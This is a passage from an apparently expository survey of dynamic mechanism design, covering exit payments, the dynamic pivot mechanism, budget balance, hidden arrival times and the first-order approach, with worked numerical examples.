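The losses are measured relative to an agent for whom the action is intended, so they can be negative. In each row the difference in carriers is smaller than the loss, as honesty requires. But C3 fails because the largest number in the middle column, −0.055, exceeds the smallest in the right-hand column, −0.0775.

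C3 is a sufficient condition, so a rule that satisfies it is safe as long as agents also stay when they should. If a rule fails C3, it may still work, and the designer can check by computing the charges from C1 and testing the actions directly. With the charge of a²/2, for example, an agent who makes a mistake of 0.1 loses 0.005 and does not recover it in later rounds.

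## When one agent's exit affects the others

When an agent's reward depends on who else takes part, the right payments depend on what each agent expects the others to do. An exit payment offered to everyone also changes those expectations, so it can cause many more departures than the designer would predict by looking at one agent at a time.

Suppose two friends subscribe to an online game and are in the last month of their contract. Each privately learns how much he will enjoy playing, a state s drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and they decide at the same moment whether to stay. The month costs 0.6, and the game is worth an extra 0.5 to a player whose friend also plays. Staying is worth s − 0.1 if the friend stays and s − 0.6 if he leaves.

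Let c be the probability that a player's friend leaves. Staying is then worth s + 0.5(1 − c) − 0.6 on average. The player leaves if this is less than the exit payment φ, which means his state is below 0.1 + φ + 0.5c. Because states are uniform, this cutoff is also the probability that he leaves. If each friend is right about the other, the two probabilities agree:

c = 0.1 + φ + 0.5c, which gives c = 0.2 + 2φ.

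| Exit payment φ | Cutoff if the friend were sure to stay | Actual cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (a fee) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Raising the payment from 0 to 0.1 moves the cutoff from 0.2 to 0.4, twice as far as it would if the friend were sure to stay. The payment directly adds 0.1. Each player then expects the other to be less likely to stay, which adds 0.05. That makes both less likely to stay again, which adds 0.025, and so on, for a total increase of 0.2.

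A firm that wants players below 0.3 to leave, and assumes that friends always stay, would offer 0.2 for leaving. The cutoff would then be 0.6, and twice as many players would leave as the firm wanted. The firm can find the right payment by working backwards from its target. If players below 0.3 leave, a player's friend stays with probability 0.7, so staying is worth 0.3 + 0.35 − 0.6 = 0.05 to a player at the cutoff. An exit payment of 0.05 therefore gives the cutoff the firm wants.

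Without payments, too many players leave, because each ignores the 0.5 that his friend loses when he goes. The two friends together gain 0.64 on average when the cutoff is 0.2, and 0.8 when both always stay. An exit fee of 0.1 is enough to keep them both, so neither ever pays it.

### Conjectures that come true

For any number of rounds, Zhang and Zhu define an agent's conjecture as a probability for each combination of dates on which the others might leave. Given these conjectures, each agent chooses his best exit date in each state he might be in. Averaging over those states gives a probability for each of his possible exit dates. The conjectures must be correct, meaning that these probabilities match the ones the others started with. Such a set of conjectures is a *fixed point*, because the procedure returns the conjectures it began with.

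Zhang and Zhu's Lemma 2 establishes that a fixed point exists after every history, provided that agents who stay take the right actions. The game illustrates why, since its cutoff 0.1 + φ + 0.5c changes smoothly with the conjecture c and, with a small payment, always lies between 0 and 1. As c goes from 0 to 1, the cutoff starts above c and ends below it, so the two must be equal somewhere in between.

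The principal needs more than this, because she wants a particular pattern of exits. Zhang and Zhu have her compute the probabilities of leaving that her chosen exit regions imply and check that they are a fixed point, a condition they call FP. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it compares only how many agents leave, not which ones. Suppose the firm wants the heaviest players, those above 0.8, to leave, and posts no exit payment. The intended probability of leaving is 0.2. If a player believes this probability, he leaves when his state is below 0.2, which also happens with probability 0.2. FP therefore holds, even though the firm loses its lightest players and keeps the heaviest.

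Zhang and Zhu give two situations in which matching the probabilities is enough, if the payments also meet their other conditions:

- The exit region contains the states in which an agent gains least from the current round, and its boundaries all give the same gain. One posted payment can then separate the states inside the region from those outside.
- The principal knows at the start of the round which interval each agent's state is in, though not the state itself, and can post a different payment for each interval.

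The firm that wants to lose its heaviest players is in neither situation.

Their formula for the intended probabilities also needs care when there are several rounds. For each round, it gives the probability that an agent's state is in the exit region, calculated as if everyone stayed until the end, but an agent can leave only once. Suppose the principal wants agents with states in the bottom fifth to leave in each of two rounds, and agents draw a fresh state in round 2. The formula gives 0.2 for both rounds, but the correct probabilities are 0.2 for round 1, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for round 2, and 0.64 for never leaving. A conjecture based on the formula would overstate departures in round 2, and the exit payment calculated from it would be wrong.

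An agent can also react to other agents' departures. Suppose an agent will gain 2 next round if his partner is still there and lose 1 if he is not, and the partner has an even chance of leaving this round and will not leave later. Planning to stay for both rounds gives the agent an expected payoff of 0.5 next round, while waiting to see what the partner does and leaving only if he leaves gives 1. The round-by-round form of the staying value should therefore average over the others' departures as well as over the agent's own next state.

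### When several exit patterns are possible

The game between the two friends has only one fixed point, because the company each player expects matters only moderately. Suppose instead that each player gets 2 if both stay, and a player who stays alone gets −1. If each expects the other to stay, both stay and get 2. If each expects the other to leave, both leave and get 0, which is better than staying alone. Both outcomes are equilibria, and players who were certain to coordinate on the first would see no reason for the firm to worry about the second.

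Obedience, as Zhang and Zhu define it, requires only that the intended pattern be one of the equilibria. Novikov calls this partial implementation in his survey and contrasts it with judging a scheme by the equilibrium that is worst for the principal. A game with no exit fee is worth 4 to the two players under partial implementation, but nothing when judged by that worst equilibrium.

An exit fee above 1 removes the bad equilibrium. Leaving then costs more than staying alone, so each player stays whatever he expects the other to do, and nobody pays the fee. The firm can get the same result without a fee by promising slightly more than 1 to any player left alone. This fits a result that Novikov reports for incentive problems, where an arbitrarily small bonus on top of the reward is enough to move from the first standard to the second. Here the reward must first cover the loss of 1. The firm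 pays nothing as long as both players stay, but it has to pay if one of them leaves for a reason outside the model.

A published fee above 1 that applies only to the first player is also enough, because he is sure to stay and the second then gains 2 by staying too.

Differences between players can reduce the fee a great deal. Suppose staying is worth s − 1.2 to a player on his own and 1.5 more with company, with s again uniform and private. A player now leaves if his state is below 1.5c − 0.3. Three patterns are equilibria: both always stay, both leave if their states are below 0.6, and both always leave. A player in state 0 loses 1.2 if he stays alone, so it would take a fee of 1.2 to make him stay regardless of his friend. Yet a fee of 0.25 is enough to leave "both always stay" as the only equilibrium:

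1. Even if his friend is sure to leave, a player above 0.95 prefers losing less than 0.25 on the game to paying the fee.
2. His friend therefore stays with a probability of at least 0.05. This company is worth 0.075 on average, so every player above 0.875 stays.
3. Repeating the argument brings the cutoff down to 0.76, 0.59, 0.34 and then 0.

Any fee above 0.2 works this way. The argument assumes that players know the distribution of states and trust each other to follow several steps of reasoning. A designer who doubts that should use the larger fee, or the promise to lone players.

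The two examples with private states also give a rough test for a single equilibrium. There is only one if a one-point increase in the expected chance of leaving raises the cutoff by less than one point, because each round of adjustment is then smaller than the last. The cutoff rises by 0.5 points in the first game and 1.5 points in the second, where each round of adjustment can be larger than the last.

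### Charging each agent for what he costs the others

A designer can't look up a single best arrangement for the friends' games, but there is a useful benchmark when the principal wants to maximise the total benefit and can direct who gets what. Economists often call such a principal the planner. Bergemann and Välimäki solve the planner's problem with the *dynamic pivot mechanism*, in which each agent pays, in each round, the loss that his presence causes the others.

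Let W be the largest total benefit that everyone can expect from now on, and W₋ᵢ the largest total that the agents other than i could expect if the planner considered only them. Agent i's *marginal contribution* is W − W₋ᵢ. In each round, the planner charges him the sum of two amounts:

- what the others lose this round, because she follows the plan that is best for everyone instead of the one that is best for them;
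- the expected fall in what the others can achieve from the next round on, as a result of this round's decision.

With these charges, what agent i expects to keep after paying is exactly his marginal contribution.

Suppose the planner has one item to lend out in each of two rounds. Agent A values it at 5 in either round. Agent B values it at 10 with probability 0.4 and at 0 otherwise. His value is the same in both rounds, and he learns it only by using the item. If the planner always lends the item to A, the total value is 10. If she lends it to B first, the expected value in round 1 is 4. In round 2 she lends it to B if he liked it and to A if he did not, for an expected value of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. The expected total is 11, so B should try it first, although he expects less from it than A does.

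| | Round 1 | Round 2, B values it at 10 | Round 2, B values it at 0 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the item | B | B | A | |
| B pays | 5 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| B's gain after paying | −1 on average | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| A's gain after paying | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

B pays 5 in round 1 because A would otherwise have had the item. B expects only 4 from it, but the trial also gives him a 0.4 chance of gaining 5 in round 2, which adds 2. His expected total is therefore 1, which is the 11 that the two agents expect together before payments, minus the 10 that A would get from having the item twice. A never pays, because B loses nothing when A has the item in round 2. A's expected total is 3, which is 11 minus the 8 that B would expect from having the item twice.

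B cannot gain by lying. His payoff is the total benefit of the plan his reports lead to, minus 10, and his reports do not affect the 10. He therefore wants the planner to choose the plan with the largest total, which she can do only if he is honest. For example, if the trial disappointed B and he still claimed to value the item at 10, he would pay 5 for something worthless to him.

The same construction gives every agent a reason to stay. The planner could always choose the plan that is best for the others alone, and agent i would then get whatever that plan brings him. W is at least W₋ᵢ plus this amount, so his marginal contribution is at least what he would get by opting out. This holds after every history, even if he knows the others' current states. However, an agent can still end up with a loss. With probability 0.6, B has paid 5 for an item he does not value and gets nothing back, so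 the mechanism fails the guarantee on the realised total.

An agent's departure does not hurt the others as a group, if the group includes the planner. If B left at the start, A would gain 10 instead of 3 and the planner would lose her 7. Because A would benefit from B's exit, the planner should not let agents influence who leaves by ordinary bidding. Bergemann and Välimäki illustrate this with a facility that can do one task per round. Bidder 1 has an endless supply of tasks, and bidder 2 has only one. Suppose each of bidder 1's tasks is worth 5, bidder 2's is worth 4, and both value a gain in the next round at 0.9 of the same gain now. The facility should always work for bidder 1, for a total discounted value of 50.

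If the facility were sold by ascending auction each round, bidder 2 would bid up to 4 every time. Bidder 1 could outbid him every round and keep 1 a round, worth 10 in all. But he would do better to let bidder 2 win once and leave, because he could then use the facility for free, which is worth 45. Under the pivot mechanism, bidder 1 pays only 0.4 a round, the loss from delaying bidder 2's task by one round. He keeps 4.6 a round, worth 46 in all, so he has no reason to get bidder 2 to leave.

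The price can also be higher than any rival's expected value. Suppose a third agent, C, has the same prospects as B. Without B, the planner would try C first and could again expect 11. If she tries B, A and C can get at most 5 in round 2, so B pays 6 in round 1, although neither A nor C expects more than 5 from using the item in that round. The extra 1 is the value of learning about C, which B's turn prevents. B's marginal contribution and expected gain are now both zero.

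### Why the payments cannot move to other rounds

A principal who only needs agents to be willing to sign can usually collect the same expected sum earlier or later. Bergemann and Välimäki narrow this choice by requiring *efficient exit*, which means that an agent neither pays nor receives anything once he can no longer affect the efficient decision, now or later. After a failed trial, for example, B drops out with no fee or refund. This rule suits a principal and agents who cannot commit to future payments, and it saves the principal from keeping records on agents who can no longer affect the decision.

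In the example, the planner could spare B his expected loss in round 1 by charging him 4 then and 7.5 in round 2 if he wants the item again. His expected total would still be 4 − 4 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. But if the agent in B's place might instead want the item only in round 1 and value it at 4.5, he could pretend to be B and get it for 4, though A values it at 5. If the planner charged more than 5 in round 1 and less in round 2, an agent who wanted the item only in round 1 and valued it at 5.5 could refuse the price, even though he should have it.

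The uniqueness theorem depends on these short-lived agents. Bergemann and Välimäki assume that each agent's possible preferences include having no interest in anything, now or ever, and valuing any one decision today at any positive amount and nothing afterwards. They call this diverse preferences. The dynamic pivot mechanism is then the only efficient mechanism in which honesty is best and taking part is worthwhile, whatever the others' current states, and exit is efficient. Without diverse preferences, other schedules may work. A planner who knows that every agent is like A or B can safely charge 4 and then 7.5.

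The planner also needs less power to commit than a principal who maximises revenue. The plan that maximises the total benefit today is still the best one when the next round comes, so she has no reason to abandon it. Because the payments depend only on current reports, she has to commit to just this round's payments.

### Where the money goes

In the example, the planner collects 7 of the 11 that the item creates. This is a drawback if A and B own the item jointly and no outsider should have the money. The planner never runs a deficit, because she charges each agent for a loss to the others and never pays anyone. That result assumes she keeps the same options when an agent is absent, which is not true in the online game because a player's presence is what benefits his friend. Suppose both friends have a state of 0.8. Together they gain 1.4, and either alone would gain 0.2, so each has a marginal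 contribution of 1.2. Giving both friends their marginal contributions would take 2.4, but the game creates only 1.4, so the planner would have to add 1. The fee of 0.1 keeps both friends at no cost, but only if she can collect it from someone who leaves. With free exit, she may have to choose between keeping everyone and balancing her budget.

*An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Athey and Segal, 2013) shows when an efficient mechanism can also balance its budget, so that all the money goes back to the agents. Its first mechanism is efficient and makes honesty best for each agent whatever the others know, but does not balance the budget. It requires only *private values*, meaning that what the others know does not directly affect an agent's payoff. One simple scheme of this kind, which Bergemann and Välimäki trace to work by Cavallo, Parkes and Singh, pays each agent the total value that the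 others receive. In the example, A and B would each expect 11, and the planner would have to put in 11 of her own.

For the balanced version, Athey and Segal build on the static scheme of Arrow and of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet. In the item example, such a scheme can work as follows. Before B reports whether he liked the item, A expects 0.6 × 5 = 3 from round 2. If B reports that he liked it, A's expected value falls from 3 to 0, so B pays A 3. If B reports that he did not, it rises from 3 to 5, so A pays B 2. The difference between the two reports is 5, the same as under the pivot mechanism, so B is honest. A ends up with 3 either way. After these payments, B expects 4 from round 1 and 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 2 = 4 from round 2, for a total of 8. Together they get the full 11, and a fixed payment at signing can divide it in any other way.

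This scheme does not ensure that agents stay. If A owned the item, he could take it home after round 1 and get 5 instead of 3. Athey and Segal show that the mechanism can be self-enforcing if the agents are patient enough and their states form an *ergodic* finite Markov chain, meaning that there are finitely many states and an agent's starting state doesn't affect how often he is in each one in the long run. Each agent then stands to lose about the same large future gain by leaving, whatever his current state. This argument works only if the relationship has no last round. In Zhang and Zhu's model, which has a fixed final round, an agent near the end has little future gain to lose, so the designer has to rely on exit payments and fees.

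### What independence is for

To balance the budget, Athey and Segal require that no agent's private information directly affect the distribution of another's. A is willing to fund B's payments because he expects them to average out to zero. Suppose instead that, before round 2, A privately received a clue that B's chance of liking the item was either 0.8 or 0, with even odds, and that the planner used A's report of the clue to calculate A's prospects. If A always reported 0, she would set his prospect at 5, and he would end up with 5 in every case instead of an average of 3. The planner could ignore the clue in this example, but she cannot ignore a report that she also needs for deciding who gets the item.

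Bergemann and Välimäki assume independence throughout. Under this assumption, an agent's report can change his price only by changing the decision. If A had never used the item and B's experience also predicted how much A would like it, B could lower the price he pays in round 2 by saying that the item was good but not very good.

When agents decide for themselves when to leave, their conjectures are simpler if their tastes are independent. If the two friends' tastes moved together, a bored player would expect less company than an enthusiastic one, so c would vary with the player's state. The designer would then have to find a fixed point for a whole function instead of a single number. Boredom would also give a player a second reason to leave, because it would lower the company she expects.

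## When agents also choose when to join

Zhang and Zhu's model starts with a fixed set of agents, and *Dynamic Market Design* (2026) describes the literature on changing private information as doing the same. But people choose when to sign up for a phone contract or a gym. If the principal cannot see when someone first became interested, that arrival date is also private information, and the person can misreport it by waiting to sign up. People can pretend to have arrived later than they did but not earlier, because nobody can sign up before arriving.

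Suppose a buyer wants one unit of a good. It is worth 2 to him now, and next round it will be worth 4 or 0 with equal chance. He values a gain next round at 0.9 of the same gain now, and the seller charges a constant fee of 1.5. Buying now gives him 0.5. If he waits, he buys only if his value has risen to 4, so he expects 0.9 × ½ × (4 − 1.5) = 1.125. He therefore waits, although he would have bought at once if the offer were never coming back. At a fee of p, he buys now only if

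2 − p ≥ 0.9 × ½ × (4 − p),

which means that p is at most about 0.36.

This buyer's outside option is the mechanism itself, one round later. If V(s) is what a buyer expects when he joins in state s, and δ is the discount factor, he joins at once only if

V(s) ≥ δ·E[V(s′)],

where s′ is his next state, and only if no longer plan of waiting does better either. The usual participation constraint then holds automatically, because one way to wait is never to join.

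A seller who knows that the buyer has just arrived can charge 2 now and 4 next round, and collects 2. If new buyers arrive every round and she cannot tell them from those who waited, she must offer both groups the same terms. The best constant fee is then 4, which earns 0.9 × ½ × 4 = 1.8, because every buyer waits a round and only half of them buy. She could instead keep the fee of 1.5 and pay each buyer a welcome bonus when he first turns up, whether or not he buys. A buyer who waits a round loses a tenth of the bonus's value, and this loss has to outweigh the 0.625 he gains by waiting, so she would have to pay him 6.25.

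### A standing offer to buyers whose values drift

In *Progressive participation*, Bergemann and Strack (2022) find the seller's best terms in a continuous-time version of this problem. Each buyer enjoys the good at every moment he has it, and his value for it follows a *geometric Brownian motion*. Over any short interval, the value rises or falls by a random percentage that averages zero, so it is always positive and the best forecast of its future level is its current one. Buyers leave the market at random at rate γ, and new ones replace them. The seller has no costs and sees neither arrivals nor values. Her terms may depend on how long ago a buyer joined and what he has reported since, but not on the calendar date. Within these limits she can use any contract, including selling, leasing or buying back the good.

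If the seller could see when buyers arrive, she would make each buyer only one offer, on arrival. When initial values are uniform between 0 and 1, her best price for permanent use is 0.5 per unit of time, which she can collect as a single payment. Buyers who arrive with values below 0.5 never get the good, even if their values rise later.

If the seller makes this a standing offer, a buyer with a value of 0.51 will not take it yet. He gains almost nothing by buying now, and he could gain much more if his value rises. Bergemann and Strack show that he waits until his value reaches β/(β − 1) times the price, where

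β = ½ + ½·√(1 + 8(r + γ)/σ²).

Here r is the discount rate and σ measures how fast values move. β is always above 1 and is close to 1 when buyers are patient and their values are volatile. At β = 1.5, a buyer waits until his value is three times the price. With a price of 0.5, nobody would buy on arrival, because the highest initial value is 1.

The seller responds by lowering the price, but buyers still wait longer than they would if she could see them arrive. In the uniform case, the best price is ½(β² − 1)/β² and buyers join when their value reaches ½(β + 1)/β. These formulas give the following results, with revenue and buyers' gains expressed as steady flows per unit of time:

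| | Price | Value at which buyers join | Share joining on arrival | Revenue | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1.5 | 0.28 | 0.83 | 17% | 0.139 | 0.292 |
| β = 3 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 33% | 0.222 | 0.167 |
| β = 6 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 42% | 0.243 | 0.135 |
| Seller sees arrivals | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.125 |

At β = 1.5, hidden arrivals reduce the seller's revenue by 44 per cent. Buyers gain more than she loses, because some of those she would have turned away permanently now buy later. In an earlier draft, Bergemann and Strack note that hidden arrivals can also raise the price, although they always raise the joining value.

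Some buyers thus join on arrival, and others join later, at the random time when their value first reaches the threshold. Some buyers never join under the assumptions in Bergemann and Strack's paper, although Bergemann and Strack write that every buyer eventually buys. A value that starts at θ and has no upward drift reaches a threshold x with probability θ/x, even if the buyer stays in the market for ever. At β = 1.5, at most 58 per cent of buyers ever join.

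### Why a posted price is enough

The proof that no other stationary contract earns more relies on the convexity of V(θ), the payoff of a buyer who joins with value θ. As in the single sale, the slope of V is the amount of the good the buyer expects to get, here with later use discounted and each moment weighted by the impulse response. This amount cannot fall as θ rises, so V is convex.

V also cannot have a kink. Under a now-or-never offer, a buyer's payoff is zero for values up to 0.5 and then rises in a straight line, so it has a kink at 0.5. A buyer at the kink gains more from a rise in his value than he loses from an equal fall. During a short wait of length t, his value typically moves by an amount proportional to √t, so his expected gain from waiting is also proportional to √t. The loss from delay is proportional to t. Halving the wait halves the loss but reduces the gain by only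 about 30 per cent, so a short enough wait is always worthwhile.

Nor can V rise too steeply. Consider a buyer with value θ who plans to join when his value first reaches some higher x. Allowing for the delay and the chance that he never gets there, a gain at that moment is worth (θ/x)^β of the same gain now. He joins at once only if

V(θ) ≥ (θ/x)^β · V(x).

For example, at β = 1.5, a buyer with a value of 0.4 must expect at least 35 per cent of what a buyer with a value of 0.8 expects. Because the inequality holds for every x above θ, the slope of V at θ is at most β·V(θ)/θ.

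By the envelope formula, the seller's revenue depends only on V, so she can choose one curve instead of solving a problem with many dates. Bergemann and Strack first rule out only these simple waiting plans and ignore every other lie, which gives an upper bound on revenue. In the best solution, V rises as steeply as the limit on its slope allows until the slope corresponds to having the good forever, and then V is a straight line. A posted price gives buyers exactly this payoff, so it earns the most that any stationary contract could, and the seller does not use welcome bonuses.

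The result depends on the seller having no cost while the good is in use. Bergemann and Strack numerically solve an example with such a cost and find a menu in which a buyer who pays more up front pays less for later use. Buyers with low values join at once and start using the good only if their values rise. Buyers in the model do not compete with one another, and they leave the market at random instead of choosing when to go. A buyer who has paid in full has no reason to give up a good that he still values. If he paid in instalments and could cancel, he might do so once his value fell below the price, and the seller would again have to plan for exit.

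### When high values do not last

Bergemann and Strack do not establish whether the seller could earn more by changing her terms over time. Garrett (2016), in *Intertemporal price discrimination*, studies a seller who commits to a path of prices. Buyers arrive steadily, want one unit each and may drop out at random, and each buyer's value switches between low and high. If values never changed, a constant price would be best, because a later discount would tempt earlier buyers with high values to wait for it. When values change, a buyer with a high value may no longer want the good by the time the discount comes, so he is willing to pay more now.

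The best path depends on the ratio of the high value to the low one:

- If the ratio is small, the seller sets a constant price below the low value, and everyone buys on arrival.
- If it is large, she charges the high value, perhaps after a single sale at the start.
- In between, she holds sales at regular intervals. Buyers with high values buy on arrival, and the others wait for the next sale. The price drifts down as the sale approaches, because waiting becomes more tempting, and jumps up afterwards.

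In Garrett's illustration, a buyer's value is either 1 or 1.65. Within a year, a high value has a one-in-four chance of falling, and a low value has a 7 per cent chance of rising. His formulas imply a sale about every six months at a price of 0.93, after which the price jumps to 1.16. The sale price is below 1 because a buyer with a low value needs a discount to buy now rather than wait to see if his value rises. This schedule earns only about 0.1 per cent more than the best constant price. If the high value were 2, the sales would be about 3.6 years apart, and if it were above about 2.76, the regular sales would stop.

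Garrett does not expect the argument for sales to apply when impulse responses stay at one, as in a random walk, because a buyer with a high value then has no reason to expect that value to fall. Geometric Brownian motion is similar, since its impulse response averages one. Bergemann and Strack suspect that a constant price remains the best policy of any kind when values move slowly or people discount little, but they have not proved it. A designer therefore needs to know how long high values last to choose between a standing price and periodic sales. Garrett's model also leaves out competition, because its buyers are too small to affect one another and supply is unlimited.

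### Arriving when others are competing

When agents want the same thing, an agent who chooses when to join also chooses whom to compete against. Suppose a seller auctions one item in each of two rounds, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. A patient buyer values an item at 10 in either round. One rival is present only in the first round and values an item at 8. Another arrives in the second round and values an item at 5. If the patient buyer bids in the first round, he wins, pays 8 and gains 2. If he waits until the second round to join, he pays 5 and gains 5.

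*An MDP-Based Approach to Online Mechanism Design* (Parkes and Singh, 2003) describes a mechanism that removes agents' reason to hide their arrival. Each agent privately knows when he arrives, when he must leave and what he values. The planner knows the probabilities of future arrivals and chooses the plan with the largest expected total value. An agent pays what the plan turns out to be worth to him, minus the amount his arrival added to the expected total. His net gain is therefore that amount, much as in the pivot mechanism.

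In the auction example, the best plan gives the first item to the impatient rival and the second to the patient buyer, for a total of 18. Without the patient buyer, the total would be 13. His gain equals the 5 he adds, so he pays 5 for an item worth 10 to him. He can report his arrival at once because the planner delays his purchase for him. Parkes and Singh prove that immediate and honest reporting is an equilibrium if the planner can postpone decisions in this way. If she had to answer each request immediately, she would give him the first item and charge him 8, and he would again delay reporting his arrival.

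The result requires the planner to have a correct model of arrivals and the other agents to be honest, since her forecasts would otherwise be wrong. Agents are willing to take part if a newcomer never lowers the total value, a condition that would fail for a robot that blocks the others' way. The planner avoids an expected deficit if newcomers never benefit the others, a condition that the two friends in the online game would violate. The goal is total benefit, not revenue, and an agent's private information does not change after he arrives.

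*Revenue-Maximizing Mechanisms with Strategic Customers and Unknown, Markovian Demand* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Strack, 2018) studies a seller who wants to maximize revenue from a fixed stock of identical items. Buyers have unchanging values and arrive at a rate she does not know. Each arrival makes her more optimistic about demand and raises the price she wants, so a buyer might prefer to stay hidden. The paper proves that if her forecast depends only on the date and the number of arrivals so far, the payments that are best when she sees arrivals are still best, and earn the same, when she does not. She then treats a buyer who turns up late as if he had just arrived. Under her best rule, arriving earlier never means getting the item later. A buyer who hides may get a lower price if nobody else comes, but he may also lose the item to someone who does, and the second effect is at least as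 large.

This seller loses no revenue when buyers' arrivals are hidden, whereas Bergemann and Strack's seller can lose almost half of hers. A buyer whose value never changes learns nothing about it by waiting, so he can gain from delay only by getting better terms. The seller does at least as well with patient buyers as with buyers who leave if they cannot buy at once, because she can return to those she passed over.

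This can fail if the seller learns about demand from when buyers arrive as well as from how many arrive. Suppose the gaps between arrivals are all between 1 and 2 units of time, or all between 2 and 3, and the seller does not know which. If nobody has arrived by time 2, she concludes that demand is slow and cuts her price. A buyer who arrives just before time 2, with a value between the two prices, can hide for one unit of time and be sure to get the item at the lower price, because nobody else can arrive in the meantime. The seller has to pay early arrivals to come forward or change who gets the item, and either lowers her revenue.

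The best mechanism charges each buyer a personal price based on everything that happened before he arrived, which is hard to run in practice. Gershkov and colleagues therefore also test a simple version, in which the seller starts with a low price to learn about demand and then chooses a price schedule based on the result. In an example where the arrival rate is either 1 or 20, this version earns a seller with five items 97.5 per cent of what she would get if she knew the rate, and at least 98 per cent if she has ten or more. Learning matters more in another example with a single item, where a seller who never updates her forecast earns 19 per cent less than the optimum.

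### Recent work

Papers since 2024 have extended the analysis of changing populations, mostly assuming that agents' values stay fixed. Correa, Cristi and Vargas Koch (2024), in *The Simplicity of Optimal Dynamic Mechanisms*, study a large market in which the seller cannot tell when buyers arrived. They prove that the best mechanism that treats all buyers alike offers, in each period, a price for getting the good for certain and a cheaper lottery for it. The lottery is needed only when stock is limited. Suppose buyers with a total demand of one unit arrive in the first period and value the good at 1, buyers with the same total demand arrive in the second and value it at 2/3, and the seller has 1.5 units. With prices alone, she earns 1. If she sells one unit at 5/6 and then offers the remaining half unit by lottery at 2/3, she earns 7/6. An early buyer gains nothing by waiting, because he would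 then have only an even chance of getting the good.

The closest model with competition is in Che and Choi's (2025) *Optimal Auction Design for Dynamic Stochastic Environments*. Buyers and items arrive at random, and the seller can keep buyers waiting in a queue, at a cost to them. She gives each new item to the buyer in the queue with the highest value. She lets the queue grow to a given length only if everyone in it has a value above a threshold that rises with the length, and otherwise removes the buyer with the lowest value.

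The winner pays the lowest bid that would eventually have won him an item, so his price depends on who came before and after him. In one of Che and Choi's examples, the thresholds for queues of one, two and three buyers are 1, 2 and 4, and a buyer with a value of 6 wins against one with a value of 3:

- He pays 2 if another item arrives soon afterwards, since he could have won that one instead.
- He pays 3 if two buyers with values of 5 arrive first, because losing now would have led to his removal from the queue.
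- He pays 4 if he had earlier stayed in a queue of three.

In an auction for an item, honest bidding is best whatever the others do, provided that buyers cannot see the queue and the seller holds each of them to his first bid. Buyers therefore do not need to guess who else will join or leave. They can leave the queue at any time, but their values never change, and a buyer who declines to join on arrival cannot come back. *Dynamic Mechanism Design without Monetary Transfers* (2026) also uses thresholds for admission and allocation, in settings such as public housing where the principal charges nothing.

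Most work still studies either fixed participants whose values change or changing participants whose values are fixed, a division that *Optimal Mechanism in a Dynamic Stochastic Knapsack Environment* (2024) attributes to Bergemann and Välimäki. A limited search of papers from 2024 to 2026 found none in which several competing agents with changing states choose both when to join and when to leave. Adding open entry to Zhang and Zhu's model would affect the exit terms as well as the transfers. Their exit payment depends only on the public history, so a principal who pays agents to leave would attract agents who join just to collect the payment, unless it also depended on how long they had taken part.

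## Choosing the best task rule and verifying it

The envelope formula determines what the agents earn under each task rule, so the principal can compare rules before working out payments. Her profit is the surplus a rule creates minus the rent it leaves to the agents. The best rule maximizes this difference, provided that agents will follow it.

The usual way to find this rule is the *first-order approach*, which Zhang and Zhu describe in three steps:

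1. Use the envelope formula to write the payments in terms of the task rule.
2. Find the most profitable rule while requiring only that the formula hold. This prevents gains from small lies but ignores large ones, so economists call it the relaxed problem.
3. Check that agents would follow this rule even if they could tell any lie, and that they would take part.

The relaxed problem leaves out some constraints, so the principal cannot earn more from any contract that satisfies all the constraints than from the relaxed solution. If that solution passes the third step, it is the best contract; otherwise, it still gives an upper bound on her profit.

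### A rule that passes the check

Suppose an agent takes part for two rounds and gets s·a in each, where s is his state and a is his action. The action costs the principal a²/2, so a = s gives the largest surplus. His first state s₁ is uniform between 0 and 1. His second is s₂ = s₁/2 + ω, where the shock ω is uniform between 0 and ½.

The impulse response is ½, so the agent's value rises with s₁ at the rate a₁ + ½·a₂ on average. As in the single sale, a larger action for agents in state s₁ also adds to the rent of the share 1 − s₁ with higher first states. If agents in state 0 earn nothing, the average rent is E[(1 − s₁)(a₁ + ½·a₂)], and the principal's profit is

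E[s₁a₁ − a₁²/2 − (1 − s₁)a₁] + E[s₂a₂ − a₂²/2 − ½(1 − s₁)a₂].

Each part contains only one of the two actions, so she can choose them separately:

a₁ = 2s₁ − 1 and a₂ = s₂ − (1 − s₁)/2,

with zero in place of any negative value. The first action is 1 − s₁ below the efficient one, and the second is half as far below it. The distortion shrinks because the first state tells the agent less about the second round than about the first.

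In round 2, the principal can get the action she wants by charging her cost of a²/2 plus a markup of (1 − s₁)/2 per unit. In round 1, she sells the agent a plan for now together with a markup for later. The envelope formula gives these terms:

| First state | Action in round 1 | Payment in round 1 | Markup in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.021 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.471 | 0.10 |
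| 1 | 1 | 0.896 | 0 |

To check large lies, suppose an agent acts in round 1 as if his state were ŝ and then makes his best choice in round 2. His payoff rises with his true state at the rate a₁ + ½·a₂, with both actions based on the terms for ŝ. These actions are larger when ŝ is higher, because a higher claim brings a bigger plan in round 1 and a lower markup in round 2. An agent who understates his state therefore gains less from each small rise in it than an honest agent does. An agent who overstates it buys more than suits him. Neither lie raises the agent's payoff, so the relaxed solution is the best contract. Letting agents leave freely does not change this, because an agent's payoff in round 2 is a₂²/2, which is never negative.

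The principal gains a lot from distorting the actions:

| Task rule | Surplus | Agent's rent | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = s in both rounds | 0.313 | 0.271 | 0.042 |
| The best rule | 0.242 | 0.081 | 0.161 |

If agents choose actions instead of reporting their states, the principal in Zhang and Zhu's model could not tell apart those with a first state below 0.5, because the public history records only actions. These agents all take the action 0, yet the best rule gives them different markups in round 2. She can let them choose a markup separately, or give them tiny actions that rise slightly with the state, which brings her as close to the best profit as she likes.

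### A rule that fails it

If the second state instead follows the process from the earlier payment example, it equals the first with probability ½ and is otherwise a fresh uniform draw. With everything else unchanged, the impulse response still averages ½, but it is always either 1 or 0.

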